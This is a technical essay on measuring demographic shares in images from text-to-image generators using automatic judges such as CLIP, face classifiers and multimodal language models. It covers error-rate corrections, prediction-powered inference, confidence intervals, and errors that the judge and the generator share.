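For some groups the honest result is that nobody knows how well the judge works. Naik and Nushi say so in their text, but their tables list only the groups with a correlation, so a reader who looks only at the tables could easily miss the gap. It would be clearer to give every group a row, with the number of human-labelled cases beside the result. For a hypothetical audit, it might look like this:

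| Group | Cases labelled by people | Recognised by the judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,600 | 1,520 (95%) | 94–96% |
| Black | 100 | 90 (90%) | 83–94% |
| Indian | 10 | 9 (90%) | 60–98% |
| Southeast Asian | 0 | Not tested | – |

The Black and Indian rows have the same percentage, but only the Black row could support a claim about the group's share. If sensitivity for the last group is measured on images from explicit prompts or on photographs, it should go in a separate column that names the source.

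It is also harder to conclude that a group is absent when CLIP hasn't been tested on it. If CLIP finds no Southeast Asian people in 2,000 images and people have checked only a few of the images, the generator may have drawn none, or CLIP may have labelled them all East Asian. Having people label a random 300 of the images would help distinguish the two cases. If they also find none, the group's share is probably below 1%, regardless of how accurate CLIP is.

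## Correcting group shares for the judge's errors

Researchers can use a judge's measured error rates to correct its group shares without relabelling every image. The correction matters most for small shares, where even an accurate judge's estimate can be twice the true figure.

### How a small error rate distorts a small share

Suppose 2% of the engineers a generator draws are women, and the judge correctly labels 95% of women (sensitivity 0.95) and 97.5% of men (specificity 0.975). Of 10,000 images, 200 show women and 9,800 show men. The judge labels 190 of the women correctly but also labels 245 of the men as women. It therefore labels 435 images, or about 4.4%, as women, and more than half of those images show men.

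Here is the same judge at other shares:

| True share of women | Share according to the judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 11.8% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 48.8% |
| 90% | 85.8% |

The judge overstates every share below a third and understates every share above it. At exactly a third, the men it mislabels and the women it misses cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for this crossing point:

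$$\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity}}=\frac{0.025}{0.075}=\frac13$$

The judge's errors badly distort ratios between small shares. If a developer raises the true share of women among generated engineers from 1% to 4%, the share measured by this judge rises from 3.4% to 6.2%, so a fourfold increase looks like less than a doubling.

### Undoing the distortion

With constant error rates, the judged share lies on a straight line against the true one, so one can solve for the true share:

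$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{judged share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

For the engineers, this gives (0.0435 + 0.975 − 1)/0.925 = 0.02, the correct 2%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It has recently come back into use for language models that grade other models' answers, in work by Lee and colleagues and in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

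The correction fixes only the group share. It shows that about 245 of the 435 images labeled as women are of men, but not which ones, so it can't help an audit that needs the right label on each image.

### A test with CLIP on Stable Diffusion's faces

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested the correction on CLIP. They generated about 2,000 images with Stable Diffusion, using prompts that began "A photo with the face of" and ended in a neutral phrase such as "a person". Four crowdworkers labelled the gender in each image or marked it as unidentifiable. All four agreed on 99% of the images, and the researchers discarded the 1% that were unidentifiable.

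CLIP then chose between "A photo of a female" and "A photo of a male". Its average accuracy was 98.7%, with a sensitivity of 0.998 for women and a specificity of 0.975. The next table shows the share of women for each prompt. The error is the absolute difference between CLIP's share and the human-labelled share, as a percentage of the latter. The last column applies the formula to the rounded error rates in the paper.

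| End of the prompt | Human labels | CLIP | Error | Corrected, as published | Corrected, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 9.14% | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 5.73% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 6.63% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 1.49% | 54.8% | 54.6% |

The relative error is six times as large for "an individual" as for "a person", although the same CLIP model judged both sets of images. Most of CLIP's mistakes are men labelled as women, and "an individual" produces more men to mislabel. It also produces fewer women, so the same number of mistakes is a larger fraction of the women's share. In percentage points, the errors are only 1.7 for "an individual" and 0.8 for "a person".

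Teo and colleagues report that the correction cut the average error from 5.75% to 0.44%. The 0.44% figure is slightly too low. Their published shares give about 0.7%, and the recalculated shares give about 1.2%. Rounding the error rates may explain some of the gap between the last two columns. By all three figures, the correction removed most of the error.

Correcting for the judge's errors would not have changed the main finding, though. Replacing "one person" with "a person" raised the share of women by 32 points, far more than an error of one or two points.

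The correction makes a bigger difference with a weaker judge. Teo and colleagues also assembled sets of celebrity photographs with known shares of black-haired people and used a classifier that detected black hair with about 88% accuracy. When 90% of the people had black hair, the classifier's estimate was 80.3%, and the correction brought it to 89.9%. When 50% did, the classifier's estimate was 50.0% because its two kinds of error cancelled out, and the corrected estimate of 50.4% was slightly worse.

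Adjusting the softmax temperature doesn't correct the shares, because every image keeps its label. For a classifier that judged whether people looked attractive, Teo and colleagues found an average error of 12.4% both before and after this adjustment, compared with 2.0% after correcting the shares.

Some newer benchmarks of generated images skip this step. In their 2026 benchmark, Luo and colleagues calculate each prompt's group shares by adding up the labels from their fine-tuned judge. The judge agreed with people about race on 98.6% of the test images, so the distortion is probably small for common groups. But if its errors are spread evenly across the other three races, a race that never appears would still get a share of about 0.5%.

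### Error rates from other pictures

Teo and colleagues corrected the shares using CLIP's error rates on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs with gender labels, rather than measuring its error rates on the generated faces. This saves a lot of labelling, but it assumes that CLIP makes mistakes at the same rates on the photographs and the generated faces.

They checked this afterwards, using their human labels. On the generated faces, sensitivity ranged from 0.99 to 1.00 and specificity from 0.97 to 0.98, depending on the prompt. These are close to the rates on the photographs. (For "an individual", the rates on generated faces do yield the published 18.7%, but the same approach doesn't reproduce the published figures for all four prompts.)

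The assumption held in a favourable case, because the prompts asked for faces and the celebrity photographs also show faces. It would fail on the varied images that Lyu and colleagues labelled, where plain CLIP recognised only about 90% of women. If 80% of the nurses in such images were women, CLIP would label about 73% of the nurses as women. Correcting that figure with the celebrity error rates would give 72%, which is still eight points too low.

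Small shares are especially sensitive to errors in the specificity value. The judged share for the engineers is 4.35%. The corrected share is 2.0% if specificity is 0.975, 0.9% if it is 0.965, and 3.0% if it is 0.985.

### How uncertain a corrected share is

Teo and colleagues calculate a corrected share and its 95% interval as follows:

1. Draw 30 batches of 400 images and calculate the judge's share in each batch.
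2. Take the average $\bar y$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the 30 shares.
3. Put the average into the correction formula.
4. Do the same with both ends of the average's 95% interval.

The last step gives

$$\frac{\bar y\pm1.96\,s/\sqrt{30}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

The published interval for "an individual", 18.2% to 19.2%, is too narrow to describe the generator. Thirty batches of 400 images total 12,000, but the dataset has only about 2,000, so the same faces recur across batches. If each of the four prompts has about 500 images, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 3.6 points either way. The published interval mainly measures how well the method recovers the share within these particular images.

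The formula also treats sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. Lee and colleagues use an interval that includes their uncertainty. Let $x$ be the corrected share, $y$ the judged share among $n$ images, and $J$ the denominator of the correction formula (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). If people labelled $m_1$ members of the group and $m_0$ others to measure the error rates, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

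$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left(\frac{y(1-y)}{n}+\frac{(1-x)^2\,\text{spec}\,(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}+\frac{x^2\,\text{sens}\,(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right)$$

Suppose the judge labelled 10,000 images of engineers, and its error rates were estimated from images of 100 women and 400 men. Treating those rates as exact gives an interval of 1.6% to 2.4% for the share of women, and including their uncertainty widens it to 0.3% to 3.7%. Generating more images would barely narrow the wider interval, because over 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity.

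For a rare group, specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity because it requires labelling only people outside the group, not its hard-to-find members. Lee and colleagues derive how to divide a labelling budget between the two, and for the engineers their rule suggests labelling about 16 men for every woman. An imprecise estimate of sensitivity has a limited effect here. If sensitivity could be anything from 60% to 100%, the corrected share of women would lie between 1.9% and 3.2%.

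When an audit covers many prompts, images from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, which widens the interval further. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in text, using GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of texts from reviews of 82 scientific papers as similar or not. The researchers resampled the 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times to get an interval for the corrected share of similar pairs. Each time, they also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the size of the labelled set (70 similar pairs and 94 others), then applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An image audit could use the same method, resampling prompts instead of papers.

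### Correcting several races at once

With more than two groups, a single sensitivity and specificity are not enough, because it matters which wrong label each group gets. The correction then needs the whole confusion matrix. Here is an invented judge that, like CLIP, often labels White people as Latino or Asian:

| | Judge: White | Judge: Latino | Judge: Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: White** | 60% | 25% | 15% |
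| **People: Latino** | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| **People: Asian** | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Suppose it reports 49.5% White, 28.5% Latino and 22% Asian. Each judged share combines contributions from all three true shares, $w$, $l$ and $a$:

$$\begin{aligned}0.60w+0.10l+0.05a&=0.495\\0.25w+0.80l+0.05a&=0.285\\0.15w+0.10l+0.90a&=0.220\end{aligned}$$

The solution is 80% White, 10% Latino and 10% Asian. The judge's errors had made a mostly White set of images look thoroughly mixed. Teo and colleagues describe this extension but didn't test it because they lacked a large enough labelled dataset.

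If the test set contains no Latino people, the second row of the matrix is unknown, and the equations no longer have a single solution. The same judged shares could also come from a generator whose people are 70% White, 20% Latino and 10% Asian, if the judge labels 52.5% of Latino people correctly, 35% as White and 12.5% as Asian. The Latino share could therefore be 10% or 20%, and generating more images would not show which is right. The unknown row also affects the estimates for other groups, since the White share differs by ten points between the two solutions.

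Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories before correcting. This makes the matrix smaller, but the merged row averages different groups, so its error rates depend on how many people from each group the generator draws.

Even a complete matrix can be too imprecise to improve every share. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items in six ordered categories and estimated the matrix from 200 labelled items. The correction clearly improved the counts for four categories but brought the other two little or no closer to their true values. The average count went from 322 to 280 for a category with a true count of 300, and from 43 to 57 for one with a true count of 50.

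### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach avoids error rates altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a judge's labels for many images with human labels for a small random sample of them. The sample shows how far the judge's share is off, and subtracting that difference corrects the share for the whole set:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{judge's share, all images}-(\text{judge's share, sample}-\text{human share, sample})$$

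Suppose CLIP labels 10,000 images of managers and reports 30% women. People label a random 500 of them and find 120 women, or 24%. On the same 500 images, CLIP labels five of the women as men and 30 of the men as women, so it reports 145 women, or 29%. CLIP's share is five points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the images is 30% − 5% = 25%.

The 95% interval is

$$25\%\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the differences}}{500}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{10{,}000}}$$

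The difference for a single image is 1 if CLIP wrongly labels the person a woman, −1 if it misses a woman and 0 if it agrees with the human label. With 35 disagreements in 500 images, the variance is 0.0675 and the interval is 25% ± 2.4 points. The human labels alone would give 24% ± 3.7 points. Without CLIP, people would need to label nearly 1,200 images to reach ± 2.4 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found a reduction of that size in human labelling on real data. They needed 189 human-labelled pictures with a classifier, and 449 without it, to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms.

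The method works for any judge and any number of groups, and it doesn't assume that the error rates stay the same elsewhere. But the labelled images must be a random sample of the audited images. Lee and colleagues point out that the method becomes biased if the group's share differs between the labelled and audited images. For example, on a labelled set with equal numbers of women and men, the judge of engineers labels 48.75% of the images as women, which is 1.25 points too low. Adding 1.25 points to the judged 4.35% gives 5.6%, which is further from the true 2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use a balanced set, because it needs only the error rates within each gender.

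A sample of labelled images drawn from all prompts together can correct the overall share but not the share for each occupation. People would have to label 22,000 images to have 500 for each of 44 occupations.

For rare groups, a judge can even make the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a version that adapts to the quality of the judge's labels. It multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

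$$\text{estimate}=\text{human share, sample}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's share, all images}-\text{judge's share, sample})$$

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The following table compares the methods' approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the judge of engineers. It assumes that people label 500 randomly chosen images and that the judge labels so many that chance hardly affects its overall share.

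| Method | True share 2% | True share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 | ±4.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.5 | ±1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 | ±1.7 |
| The same with the best weight | ±0.9 | ±1.7 |

When women make up 50% of the images, each correction more than halves the margin. At 2%, the first two are less precise than ignoring the judge, because the judge mislabels more images than there are images of women. The best weight at 2% is about 0.44, but in practice researchers have to estimate it from the sample, which would contain only about ten women, so the gain is less certain than it appears in the table.

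### When the correction fails

The Rogan-Gladen correction can reverse a comparison if the judge's error rates differ between the things compared. Suppose women make up 3% of generator A's engineers and 2% of generator B's. The judge's specificity is 0.975 on A's images but 0.95 on B's, perhaps because B draws less distinct faces. If researchers measure the error rates on A and use them for both, they get the correct 3% for A but 4.6% for B, and wrongly conclude that B draws a larger share of women.

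*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data from language models answering exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's $J$ was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and sharing the rates only if the values are similar. The same check would suit image generators and prompts, since the judge's error rates may differ between them. If they do, researchers can correct each set of images with its own rates and then combine the results, but this requires more human labels.

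Correction also becomes unreliable when the judge barely distinguishes a group from everyone else. The formula divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies every error in the judged share. In the test by Gaintseva and colleagues, $J$ for CLIP's "White" label on SDXL's images is only about 0.21 if CLIP labels 5% of other people as White. An error of one percentage point in the judged share then becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected share. On SANA's images, CLIP recognised only 5% of White people, so the same assumption gives a $J$ of 0. CLIP would then label 5% of people as White whatever the true share was, so no formula could recover that share.

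Fiedler notes that epidemiologists have long warned against correcting indiscriminately, because the corrected figure can be further from the truth on average than the raw one. In Fiedler's simulations, the weighted form of prediction-powered inference worked better with weak judges because it can rely on the human labels instead. But when $J$ is near 0, it saves almost no labelling.

A negative result is the most visible sign of trouble. It appears whenever the judged share is smaller than the judge's supposed rate of false alarms. Seshadri and colleagues found that CLIP labelled 0.2% of Stable Diffusion's programmers as women. With the error rates from celebrity photographs, the corrected share would be

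$$\frac{0.002+0.975-1}{0.998+0.975-1}=-2.4\%$$

The borrowed specificity was wrong for those images, probably because Seshadri and colleagues had kept only single faces that CLIP classified with high confidence.

A slightly negative share can also arise by chance when the true share is close to zero. Lee and colleagues cut off the interval at 0% and 100%, which is sensible for a single prompt. But an audit that replaces every negative share with zero and then averages over many occupations will overstate the group's overall share, because it removes errors in one direction but not the other. It is better to average the uncorrected shares first and apply the correction once, if the error rates are the same for all occupations.

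## Choosing between CLIP and other automatic judges

Correcting CLIP's gender shares with the same pair of error rates for every job assumes that CLIP is as likely to mislabel a male nurse as a male mechanic. This fails if CLIP uses the job as evidence of gender, and its errors would then follow the stereotypes the audit is looking for. Other judges avoid some of these errors, but they have their own weaknesses, and some share components with newer generators.

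### How CLIP and the generator can make the same mistake

Stable Diffusion 1.x encodes its prompt with CLIP's text encoder. If the embedding of "nurse" lies close to that of "woman", a prompt that doesn't mention gender can still steer the generator toward a woman. CLIP's image encoder was trained together with that text encoder, so it may place scrubs and hospital corridors near "woman" too. When CLIP judges the picture, it could then classify the person as a woman partly because of the scrubs, even without the word "nurse" as input.

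Suppose an image's similarity to "woman" minus its similarity to "man" is the sum of a contribution from the person and one from the setting, including clothing. A man facing the camera might contribute −0.030 and his scrubs +0.010, for a total of −0.020, so CLIP labels him a man. If he turns away and his contribution shrinks to −0.006, the total becomes +0.004 and the label changes to "woman". Real embeddings may not add up this simply, but the setting should matter most when the face is hard to read. When Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues cropped photographs to the eyes, CLIP labelled half of the women as men, so a small bias in the scores can decide many labels when most of the face is missing.

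Newer generators such as FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large depend less on CLIP because they combine it with T5, an encoder trained only on text. But even a generator without CLIP could share CLIP's errors, because both learn from web images in which most nurses are women.

Such errors can make a correction harmful. Here is an invented judge whose mistakes follow the stereotype:

| | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly |
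|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 98% | 88% |
| Mechanics | 88% | 98% |
| Both jobs, equal numbers | 93% | 93% |

If 90% of the generated nurses and 10% of the mechanics are women, the judge labels 89.4% and 10.6% of them as women, which is nearly right. Correcting these shares with the pooled rates of 93% gives 95.8% and 4.2%, which makes the generator look more stereotyped than it is.

### Evidence that the setting matters

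*VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset for testing this kind of dependence. It contains photographs of people at work, with women and men equally represented in the professional roles. In one test, a model has to match the picture with the caption containing the right pronoun, such as "the doctor and her patient" rather than "the doctor and his patient". The measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between people whom human annotators saw as men and those they saw as women. In the other test, the model retrieves pictures for a query that doesn't mention gender, and the researchers compare the numbers of men and women it returns.

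The tested models had trouble with gender in complex scenes, and encoders like CLIP were generally more biased than models that write captions. The direction and size of the bias varied with the model and the task, so a result for one version of CLIP may not hold for another.

Conversely, *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023) found that CLIP's recognition of objects differs with the gender of the person in the picture. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with jeans, which CLIP scored differently on women and men.

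Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, using 18,000 synthetic faces made from 100 base faces. Each base face appears in six combinations of race and gender, with 30 versions of each combination that differ in age, smile, lighting or pose. The researchers measured how much each change affected CLIP's similarity score between the image and descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person". Smiling had a larger effect than age, and lighting had about as much effect as age.

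These are social judgements, but the same design would work for gender labels. One could keep the face fixed, replace scrubs with overalls, and count how often the label changes. If it changes from "woman" to "man" for eight of 100 faces and from "man" to "woman" for one, clothing affects the judge. The test doesn't need human gender labels, though people should check that the edit didn't change the face.

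Hausladen and colleagues also found that similarity to "a photo of a person" was unusually high for Asian women and unusually low for Black men. Any procedure that uses this score to discard images without people might therefore discard more pictures of Black men.

None of these experiments measures how often CLIP mislabels generated images of male nurses. They give good reason to test for the problem, but auditors would have to measure the error rate on their own images.

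### Tracing the bias to the training data

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how closely the biases of CLIP and Stable Diffusion follow web data. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million images with captions. The researchers labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in it, then compared three quantities for each of many social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner":

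1. In the data, they took captions that mention the category and images that show only women or only men, and calculated the fraction showing women.
2. For CLIP, they compared the category's average similarity to images of women and to images of men.
3. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they generated 100 images per category and calculated the fraction showing women.

Let $\bar s_W$ and $\bar s_M$ be the category's average cosine similarity to the images of women and of men, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its similarities to all these images together. The measure for CLIP is

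$$\text{CLIP's bias}=\frac{\bar s_W-\bar s_M}{\sigma}$$

A straight line fitted to the data's gender shares explained 57–71% of the variation in CLIP's bias between categories, depending on which pictures of women and men the researchers used, and 63–64% of the variation for Stable Diffusion. The researchers summarise this as 60–70%. This figure describes differences between categories, so it doesn't mean that 60–70% of the skew for any particular job comes from the captions.

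The underlying correlations with the data are about 0.8 for both models. If the data were all that CLIP and Stable Diffusion had in common, their biases would correlate at about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Even without that assumption, two quantities that each correlate at 0.8 with a third must correlate with each other at

$$0.8^2-\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)}=0.28$$

or more. So CLIP's associations between jobs and gender can't be unrelated to those of the generator it judges, at least for these models and categories.

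The CLIP models in this comparison were open versions trained on LAION-400M. OpenAI's CLIP, which most audits use, was trained on a different, unpublished dataset, so the exact percentages may not apply to it. Girrbach and colleagues also used a multimodal language model, InternVL3, to label Stable Diffusion's images. If they had used CLIP, its errors could have created part of the resemblance they were looking for.

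The results for race were inconclusive because too few images of people who weren't White had captions that mentioned the categories. But in the data, Middle Eastern people appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as expected, and Black people about 1.5 times as often. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which probed CLIP with 374 words in ten categories of bias, found that the model's harmful stereotypes were also present in a dataset used to train CLIP models. An audit of prompts like "a criminal" should therefore check whether handcuffs or a dark alley can change CLIP's race label.

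### Scoring a method with the tool it uses

Some methods use CLIP to make a generator's images more balanced. Scoring these methods with CLIP alone is circular, and the error can be large.

Suppose 10% of the engineers in a generator's images are women, and CLIP correctly labels 90% of the women but mislabels 3% of the men as women. A developer generates many images and selects a set in which CLIP labels exactly half as women. Of every 1,000 original images, CLIP labels 90 women and 27 men as "woman", so only 77% of the selected images with that label show women. About 1% of the selected images labelled "man" also show women. The final set is therefore about 39% women, although CLIP labels half of it as women.

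The usual correction makes this worse. Using CLIP's error rates on the original images gives a corrected share of

$$\frac{0.50+0.97-1}{0.90+0.97-1}=54\%$$

The selected images contain a disproportionate share of CLIP's mistakes, so its earlier error rates no longer apply. A second judge with the same error rates, but whose mistakes were unrelated to CLIP's, would report about 37%, which the formula would correct to 39%.

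Methods that adjust the generator instead of selecting images face a similar risk. They may learn to add whatever raises CLIP's score for "woman", such as long hair or a pink background, without changing how people perceive the figure. CLIP's score can also understate a method's benefit, as it did for EquiSteer on race. Establishing the benefit requires another source of labels.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* uses CLIP to steer the images and a different model, FairFace, to label them. The method shifts the prompt's CLIP embedding to vary the race and gender of each person in a group. In a separate test that didn't rely on a classifier, 65 people compared pairs of images and chose the one with the more diverse group. They chose the new method's image over the unmodified generator's in 88.5% of judgements.

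### What the other judges need

The main alternatives differ in what they require as well as in their mistakes:

| Judge | What it needs | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | A list of descriptions | Clothes and setting affect the label; weak on race and age |
| SigLIP 2 | A list of descriptions, or labelled images for further training | Can learn the same web associations as CLIP |
| FairFace, DeepFace | A visible face that a detector can find | Hidden or drawn faces; fixed categories |
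| Multimodal language models | A question, and a large graphics processor or a paid service | Inference from the scene; different thresholds for "can't tell" |

SigLIP 2 is Google's newer model for matching images and texts. It gives similarity scores as CLIP does, so an audit can switch to it with little work. But better performance on general image tasks doesn't guarantee better labels for gender, race and age, so SigLIP 2 needs its own comparison with human raters.

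Girrbach and colleagues built their gender classifier on the original SigLIP. They trained it on images that three multimodal language models had labelled identically in most cases, with extra labels for unclear figures and for boxes containing both women and men. It was 95% and 90% accurate on two datasets of real photographs labelled by people. In a separate check of 648 images, it never confused a man with a woman. The "unclear" label reduces guessing from clothes, but the classifier still sometimes gave a gender where people had chosen "unclear", relying on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

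They also discarded any person whose bounding box was less than 30 pixels on a side, because below that size automatic labels matched human labels less than 90% of the time. An audit of crowded scenes could set a similar minimum size.

If a face classifier receives a cropped face, most of the setting can't affect its label, which is its main advantage over CLIP. However, a person whose face the detector misses gets no label.

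Multimodal language models can follow an instruction such as "label the person in front", and the better ones have matched people more closely than CLIP has on race and age. They also cost much less than human raters. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, GPT-5.4 answered a question about each of 16,479 images for about $20. Three human raters per image, at half a minute each and $12 an hour, would cost about $4,900. But the models' answers can be hard to reproduce. Two installations of the same Qwen3-VL model gave different answers for 4% of 450 images, and a company can replace or withdraw a model that it offers only as a service.

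### Three choices made in 2026

Ding and colleagues chose CLIP over DeepFace because they expected its broader training to suit varied image styles. The concern was real: their first images of receptionists were mostly clip art, which a classifier trained on photographs of faces may handle badly. However, they removed the clip art before building their composite portraits, and they report no comparison of the two judges. Their generator, Stable Diffusion XL, also reads prompts through CLIP, so their gender shares are open to the shared errors described earlier. (For the composite portraits they used a face classifier, which the main text calls OpenFace and the supplement DeepFace.)

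Luo and colleagues rejected face classifiers because they confused the main person with bystanders, and instead trained a multimodal language model on FairFace's photographs. This addresses the problem of finding the subject, but the model still learns FairFace's boundaries between races. If the model answers "unknown", the system clears the conversation and asks again, discarding the image only after repeated failures. Some ambiguous figures will therefore get a label only because the model was asked several times. The researchers describe the system as an approximation that can't replace expert judgement in ambiguous or multi-person cases.

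In the October 2026 study of groups, the researchers used FairFace, citing earlier work and their own check against the demographics named in prompts. CLIP did about as well in that check, so accuracy alone didn't favour FairFace. A stronger reason for the choice, which they don't give, is that their method already used CLIP to change the images. Bystanders were less of a problem in this study because the researchers cropped every face and wanted a label for each.

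The three choices differ partly because the images differ. CLIP is a reasonable candidate for judging gender in illustrations with one clear subject, and a face classifier is a reasonable candidate for cropped, photorealistic faces. A multimodal language model is more promising for judging the main person in a busy scene, although cropping to the largest figure first would also help CLIP and the face classifier. In each case, the choice should be based on a test on human-labelled images from the audit itself.

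### What IMPLICIT-Bench found about language models as judges

Multimodal language models also have the problem of shared error, but in a different form. *IMPLICIT-Bench* contains 1,831 scenes, each with one neutral prompt and two explicit ones. For example, "A person sprinting on a track field" has versions with "a Black person" and "a White person". The judges rate how strongly an image reflects a given stereotype, from 0 to 5. This task is broader than labelling gender or race, so the results don't measure how accurately the judges assign demographic labels.

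Twelve people rated 300 images from 100 of the scenes. The table adds the agreement between people to the correlations given earlier for the two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4:

| Type of stereotype | Images | Correlation between pairs of people | Qwen3-VL and people | Gemma-4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, gender, profession, age | 228 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All others, such as religion and nationality | 72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

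An average over twelve people, like a majority label, is easier to match than one person's rating, so the models' higher correlations in the first row don't show that they are better than a human rater. Their drop in the second row is more informative. People agreed with each other only slightly less on those images, so ambiguity alone probably doesn't explain why the models did so much worse.

The choice of judge also changed the main result. For neutral prompts, each judge chose which of two attributes an image showed, or "neither". Qwen3-VL found the stereotypical attribute in 52.5% of the images and GPT-5.4 in 37.0%. The two models chose opposite attributes for only 0.8% of images, so the gap came mostly from how often they answered "neither".

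Another experiment used Qwen3-VL both to rewrite prompts to make the images less stereotypical and to score the results. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 both rated the images as less biased after the rewriting. On a subset of 297 scenes, a combined score for low bias and faithfulness to the prompt rose by 6.1 points when Qwen3-VL rated the bias, but fell by 1.9 points when InternVL3 did, with an interval for the change from −5.6 to 1.6.

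Qwen3-VL may have favoured its own rewrites, but the experiment can't prove it. InternVL3's ratings had a correlation of only 0.46 with human ratings, so it may have missed a real improvement. The models are also related. The generator, Qwen-Image, reads prompts through Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same family as Qwen3-VL, and InternVL3 contains a Qwen2.5 language model. Human ratings of the images made from the rewrites could settle the question.

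### Why a second judge can't replace people

With two possible labels, the error rates of two judges are related to their disagreement by

$$e_1+e_2=D+2B$$

where $D$ is the fraction of images on which they disagree and $B$ the fraction on which both are wrong. If they disagree on 6% of images, their average error rate is at least 3%. Their agreement sets no useful upper limit, because $B$ could be large. Two judges that both label every male nurse as a woman would agree perfectly on male nurses.

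In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, for example, both models misread the picture of a woman with hunting trophies in the same way, so averaging their ratings would not have reduced the error.

The October study treats the close agreement between FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace as an independent check on its labels, but all three could be responding to the same hair or clothing.

A majority vote among three judges has the same limit. If each judge is wrong on 5% of images and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.7%. If all three are wrong on the same 4% of images and each is independently wrong on another 1%, the majority is still wrong on just over 4%.

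A second judge is more useful for deciding which images people should label. Suppose two judges label 10,000 images and disagree on 600. People could label all 600, plus a random 300 of the 9,400 on which the judges agree. If both judges are wrong on six of those 300, they probably share about 188 errors across the 9,400, which comparing their labels could not have revealed. The random sample should cover every occupation, since errors that follow a stereotype will probably cluster in a few.
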